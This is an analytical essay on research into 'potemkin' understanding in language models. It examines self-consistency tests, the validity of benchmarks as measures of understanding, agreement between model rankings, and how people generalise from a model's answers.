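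DeepSeek-R1's results are the hardest to explain if potemkins come from incoherence. It contradicted itself on only about 2% of its examples, and on none of the 110 about psychological biases. Yet in the first experiment it disagreed with the psychologists on 41% of the Reddit cases and failed 52% of the editing tasks. Under the researchers' distinction, a model that makes many errors but rarely contradicts itself has a consistent but incorrect idea of the concept. Alternatively, the tasks may have been hard for reasons unrelated to the concept, or the psychologists' labels may have been debatable. The incoherence test can't distinguish among these explanations because it doesn't compare the model's answers with correct ones.

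### Earlier and later tests of self-agreement

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues had already measured this kind of disagreement in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023). Their first example is ChatGPT, which in September 2023 answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8 but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They used "generator-validator consistency" to mean agreement between a model's answer and its later verdict on that answer. On some tasks they asked the model for both right and wrong answers and then had it judge them, which is essentially the design of the 2025 incoherence test. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. Its consistency ranged from 95% on factual questions to 52% on a task about writing in character.

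West and colleagues (2023) proposed a general explanation in *The Generative AI Paradox*. They hypothesized that models learn to produce expert-like output without the understanding a person would need to do so. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, both at producing responses and at choosing the right one from a list. On ten datasets, at least one model did better than people at producing responses but worse at choosing them.

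West and colleagues also had models answer questions about text they had just written, and the models often got them wrong. People answered questions about the models' text more accurately. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that people could answer simple questions about their own writing almost perfectly. Mancoridis and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, which is plausible for a short paragraph but less so for a payoff table.

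The closest follow-up on newer models is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026); Mancoridis was also first author of the potemkin paper. It reports 12 tests of self-agreement on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts that the models extracted from benchmark questions. In two of the tests, a model writes a valid or an invalid example of a concept and then judges it. On the scale of the 2025 incoherence score, the ten models together scored 0.11 for valid examples and 0.33 for invalid ones, for an average of 0.22, the same as in 2025.

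| Model | Valid examples | Invalid examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 1.44 |

The match between the two averages is partly a coincidence, because the concepts and prompts differ and one weak model raises the later average. GPT-5 and its successors are far more consistent than GPT-4o was in 2025, but consistency did not improve steadily from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. The contradictions are mostly not random slips, since when Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times each, an average of 92% of a test's runs gave its most common outcome.

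Their prompts have a weakness that the 2025 test avoided. The 2025 test used the same question for true and false examples, so a model that always said yes would score 1. In the later study, the model judges an invalid example by answering whether it is "an invalid example" of the concept. The consistent answer is therefore yes for both valid and invalid examples, and a model that always said yes would look perfectly coherent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to agree. The phrase "invalid example" is also confusing, which may be why Mistral Large denied 72% of the time that its own invalid examples were invalid.

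Some measures of self-agreement also count a preference for common phrases as a contradiction. A model asked for the name of a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart is much more likely to write "heart attack" than "myocardial infarction", though it should accept both. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability that a model writes a response with its confidence that the response is correct. For Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, the correlation between the two on an instruction-following task rose from 0.16 to 0.44 after a correction for how common the text is. On a coding task with a larger Gemma model, the same correction lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, although another version of the correction raised it slightly. The potemkin tests compare a written answer with a verdict, not two probabilities, so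 this problem doesn't affect them directly.

Training can make models more consistent. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B, an early open model, on the cases where its answer and verdict agreed, and its consistency rose from 60% to 93%. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should routinely train for consistency, because ordinary training scores each output separately and so never penalises contradictions between outputs. They propose a function φ that scores a group of outputs together, for example 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training would maximise the ordinary objective plus λ times the expected value of φ, where λ sets the weight given to consistency. The ordinary objective is still needed because a model could maximise φ alone by being consistently wrong.

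Mancoridis and Hitzig found some evidence that models can be consistent without being correct. They compared models' consistency on medical concepts with how often the models repeated mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for scores on a medical benchmark (p = 0.036). However, the comparison covers only nine models, and the association is substantially weaker without one of the 12 tests, in which a model has to recognise that its own explanation is incomplete. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept.

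## What the results imply for benchmarks and capability claims

Mancoridis and colleagues draw a wide conclusion from their two measurements: high potemkin rates "invalidate using existing benchmarks as measures of understanding". The argument has four steps:

1. Benchmarks taken from human exams work as keystone sets for people.
2. They work for language models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do.
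3. Potemkins are common, so models do not misunderstand concepts as people do.
4. Therefore existing benchmarks do not measure understanding in models.

### Testing the steps

People can pass an exam with plenty of mistakes, whereas passing a keystone set requires getting every question right. Exams are still useful because their scores correlate with how well people do at things the exam left out. Benchmarks could be useful for models in the same way. To find out, a researcher would have to compare benchmark scores with performance on use tasks across many models, good and bad. The first experiment can't show whether they are, because its models had similar keystone scores.

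The second step is logically too strong, since an exam can expose a model's mistakes even if no person makes them. But exams do miss mistakes in the way that worries Mancoridis and colleagues. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle harder numbers. Exams also rarely repeat a question in different words, although rewording can change a model's answer.

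The evidence for the third step doesn't include exam scores. The first experiment used definitions as its keystone, and the automated procedure started from single MMLU questions that the model answered correctly. A model can get one question right and still do badly on the subject. Neither test therefore shows a model scoring high on an exam and failing on the same concepts. A direct test would select models that correctly answered all the exam questions on a concept such as Nash equilibrium (a situation in a game where no player gains by changing strategy alone), then give them new games to analyse.

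Even a well-documented potemkin refutes the inference from benchmark scores to understanding only for the model that has it. If one student passes by memorising old papers, the exam may still be a good test of the others. Newer models may also do better, as the strongest ones did on the trap problems in atmospheric science. But potemkins do change the burden of proof. Examiners can usually assume that a new student will misunderstand things in familiar ways, but developers can't assume this about a new model without checking.

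The conclusion also covers more benchmarks than the argument supports. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 38.2% used human exams or other pre-existing sources, while 43.3% included questions that the benchmarks' creators wrote by hand. Mancoridis and colleagues could reply that people who write new questions rely on the same intuitions about what a right answer proves. That is plausible, but it is a different argument. Their experiment establishes a narrower claim, that for the models they tested, a correct definition of a concept was poor evidence that the model could use it reliably.

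### Three claims a score might support

Someone who sees a model score 95% on an economics exam might conclude that it will do well on similar questions, that it will do well on different tasks, or that it understands economics. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that a claim should need more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. For example, accuracy on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence of human-expert mathematical reasoning, an abstract ability that nobody can measure directly.

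Mancoridis and colleagues accept the claim about more questions of the same kind, provided that both sets of questions are random samples from one source. In practice, that condition often fails. Koyejo reports in *Compass and certificate* that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points when researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Language models also do significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues think this is probably because GSM8K had leaked into the training data.

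Mancoridis and colleagues argue that success on keystone questions guarantees success on other tasks only if there are no potemkins. This is true, but a score can help predict success on other tasks without guaranteeing it. If models with higher economics scores have also given better advice on auctions, a company can use the score to choose a model without deciding whether any of them understands auctions. Potemkins make such predictions less accurate, but how much less has to be measured.

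Researchers had questioned whether benchmarks can measure understanding before potemkins were described. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to display everything in the world. They argue that a benchmark is always finite and specific, so it can't stand for a general ability such as "language understanding". Their objection would apply even if models made exactly the same mistakes as people.

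### What benchmark scores track

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In an essay for the institute, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that benchmarks' main scientific product is the ranking of models. Image classifiers that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, trained the leading model designs on it from scratch, and got the same ranking. The accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

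A ranking can help someone choose between two models without showing that either understands anything, so Hardt's defence of benchmarks is compatible with the potemkin critique. Koyejo describes the difference as that between a compass, which shows developers the direction of improvement, and a certificate, which has to justify trust in a finished system.

With language models, even the rankings are less dependable. Hardt points out that developers train on huge collections of web text, so one model may have seen more material resembling the test than another. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026) that benchmarks aimed at similar skills can rank models in contradictory ways. They propose giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it, which brings the rankings into closer agreement. But this compares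 what models could do after extra training, which may differ from what they do as released.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks with different labels measure different things. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. A "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark often ranked the models as similarly as two benchmarks with the same label did. If the labels marked distinct abilities, benchmarks with the same label should rank the models more alike. The same general pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

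Models that do well on one kind of benchmark tend to do well on the other, which helps predict performance on different tasks but makes it harder to say which ability a score measures. The reason may be that some models are better at nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) identifies size as a major cause. Psychologists often look for a few hidden abilities that explain many test scores. Kearns found that when researchers apply the same method to language models, the main "ability" it extracts is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model.

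In Kearns's alternative, a model's size helps determine its capabilities, and those capabilities determine its scores, with some measurement error. When fitted to a public collection of benchmark results, this approach predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than an existing method based on size trends. This is progress on the claim about different tasks, but it doesn't settle the claim about understanding, because a capability in this sense is a statistical pattern in scores, not a correct interpretation of a concept.

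The format of a test matters too. In one analysis, Desai and colleagues found that sharing a scoring format predicted whether two tests ranked models similarly about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. The first potemkin experiment compared free-text definitions with yes-or-no classifications, so part of the gap may come from the change of format. This evidence is indirect, however, because Desai and colleagues studied rankings of models, not gaps between one model's scores.

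Sometimes a benchmark doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a question about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that one can't tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. *BenchMIRT*, a method that the research institute Ai2 published in September 2026, gave the same result. It recovered two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning, from 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks, without information about what each benchmark was for. Ai2 cautions that a benchmark whose score mixes several signals isn't necessarily flawed.

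These statistical methods all rely on differences between models. If every model misunderstood a concept in the same way, the questions that revealed the misunderstanding would just look hard. Finding potemkins therefore also requires evidence about which questions people tend to get right together.

Benchmark authors often skip even the basic checks. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They recommend that authors:

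- define what they want to measure
- keep other skills from affecting the score
- choose representative questions
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for leaks into training data
- compare models statistically
- analyse errors
- justify the benchmark's validity

The potemkin dataset is itself a benchmark, so the claim that potemkins are common depends on its validity. Mancoridis and colleagues define their terms and report standard errors, which is better than usual. They did not include a human baseline, but only 32.4% of the reviewed articles did.

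### How people generalise from a model's answers

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied the conclusions that people draw from a model's answers. It predates the potemkin paper and shares two authors with it. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate. The paper calls the link between the answer they saw and their new estimate the human generalisation function. The survey produced 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen to be difficult for models.

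For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people in the survey didn't change their estimate. Whether they did was partly predictable from the text of the two questions. A small language model trained on the survey predicted it with a score of 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. The survey supports an assumption behind the potemkin argument, that people extend a model's success on one question to others in a structured way.

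A model's correct answer to one question can mislead people about how it will do on another. Llama-2 70B correctly answered that Hume based morality on sympathy, but then failed to identify whether a person who stabbed someone or a person who took away their son's games for skipping school had done something clearly wrong. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

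Vafa and colleagues also show that people can get worse results from a more capable model. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may trust the first only with arithmetic but the second with all mathematics, and so get more wrong answers from the second, even though it can answer every question the first can.

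To measure this effect, they scored each pair of questions as yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where y is 1 if the model answers the second question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimated probability that it will, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. A user with weight α should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. They scaled the scores from 0 to 1 and compared eight models. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379).

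The study concludes that larger models can induce false confidence. The effect is small, since the best score at the 99% threshold was only 0.392, for the much weaker Alpaca 7B. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong. Alpaca's score and the larger model's both mean that people would have given the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. A small language model predicted these beliefs, and people's expectations may have changed since 2024.

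### Finished work and checked proofs

Some evidence of capability doesn't depend on inferring from test answers that a model understands a concept. If a model writes a program that does what a company needs, the program is useful whether or not the model understood the concepts involved. The clearest case is a mathematical proof in which a computer has checked every step, because the proof is valid even if the model has potemkins elsewhere. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

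Such results are also better evidence of understanding than a definition, because a long proof requires the correct use of many concepts. But the checker rejects wrong steps and the model can try again, so you can't tell from a finished proof how often the model misused a definition along the way. Someone who asks the same model an informal question has no checker to filter out the errors. The evidence from software is weaker still, because tests cover only some of the ways people will use a program.

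### Reliability on easy questions

Kelly and colleagues at Google designed Humanity's First Exam to measure how reliably models do things that most people find easy. Its 544 prompts come in families of four, with each family built around one original question. One such question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each original question had to be simple to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and surprising for a model to fail. At least one of five recent models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The questions are therefore not a fair sample of easy tasks, and models probably fail easy tasks in general less often than they fail these.

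Of the 18 models tested, the top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. But they passed an average of only 85.8% of prompt families when passing required 16 correct answers, from four tries at each of four prompts. A model that was right 97% of the time and made independent errors would pass only about 61% of families. The errors must therefore cluster in certain families, which suggests particular weak spots as well as random slips.

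This inconsistency resembles a potemkin because one right answer is poor evidence that the next will be right, on tasks where people would expect it to be good evidence. But a potemkin is an error about a concept, and a model that miscounts steaming mugs may have the correct concept of steam and have trouble detecting it visually. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A model can also answer the same prompt correctly on one try and incorrectly on another, whereas the definition of a potemkin assumes one fixed interpretation of the concept.

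### Is understanding more than success?

One response is that understanding is just success across enough varied tasks. On this view, potemkins show only that a definition or an exam covers too few tasks. The formal definition in the potemkin paper fits this view well, because under it a model understands a concept if its f equals f* on every string, regardless of what happens inside the model.

Mancoridis and colleagues emphasise coherence and write of "deeper internal incoherence in concept representations", although their tests compare only outputs. Under their definition, coherence can't be a separate requirement, because a model that answered every question correctly would never contradict itself. Coherence matters only for models that make mistakes, as all models do in practice.

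The case for coherence is that any test covers a finite number of tasks, and something has to justify generalizing to the rest. With people, the justification is that one rule produces all the answers. If a model contradicts itself, no single rule produces its answers. Someone who thinks success is enough can reply that a random sample justifies the same generalization without assuming anything about rules, as it does for exam questions. But Vafa and colleagues point out that people choose what to use a general-purpose model for, and that nobody can list all the uses in advance. Without knowing the full set of tasks, nobody can draw a random sample from it.

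The disagreement therefore matters most for tasks unlike any that researchers have tested. Coherence would help somewhat on those tasks, but it doesn't guarantee correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself and still made many errors.
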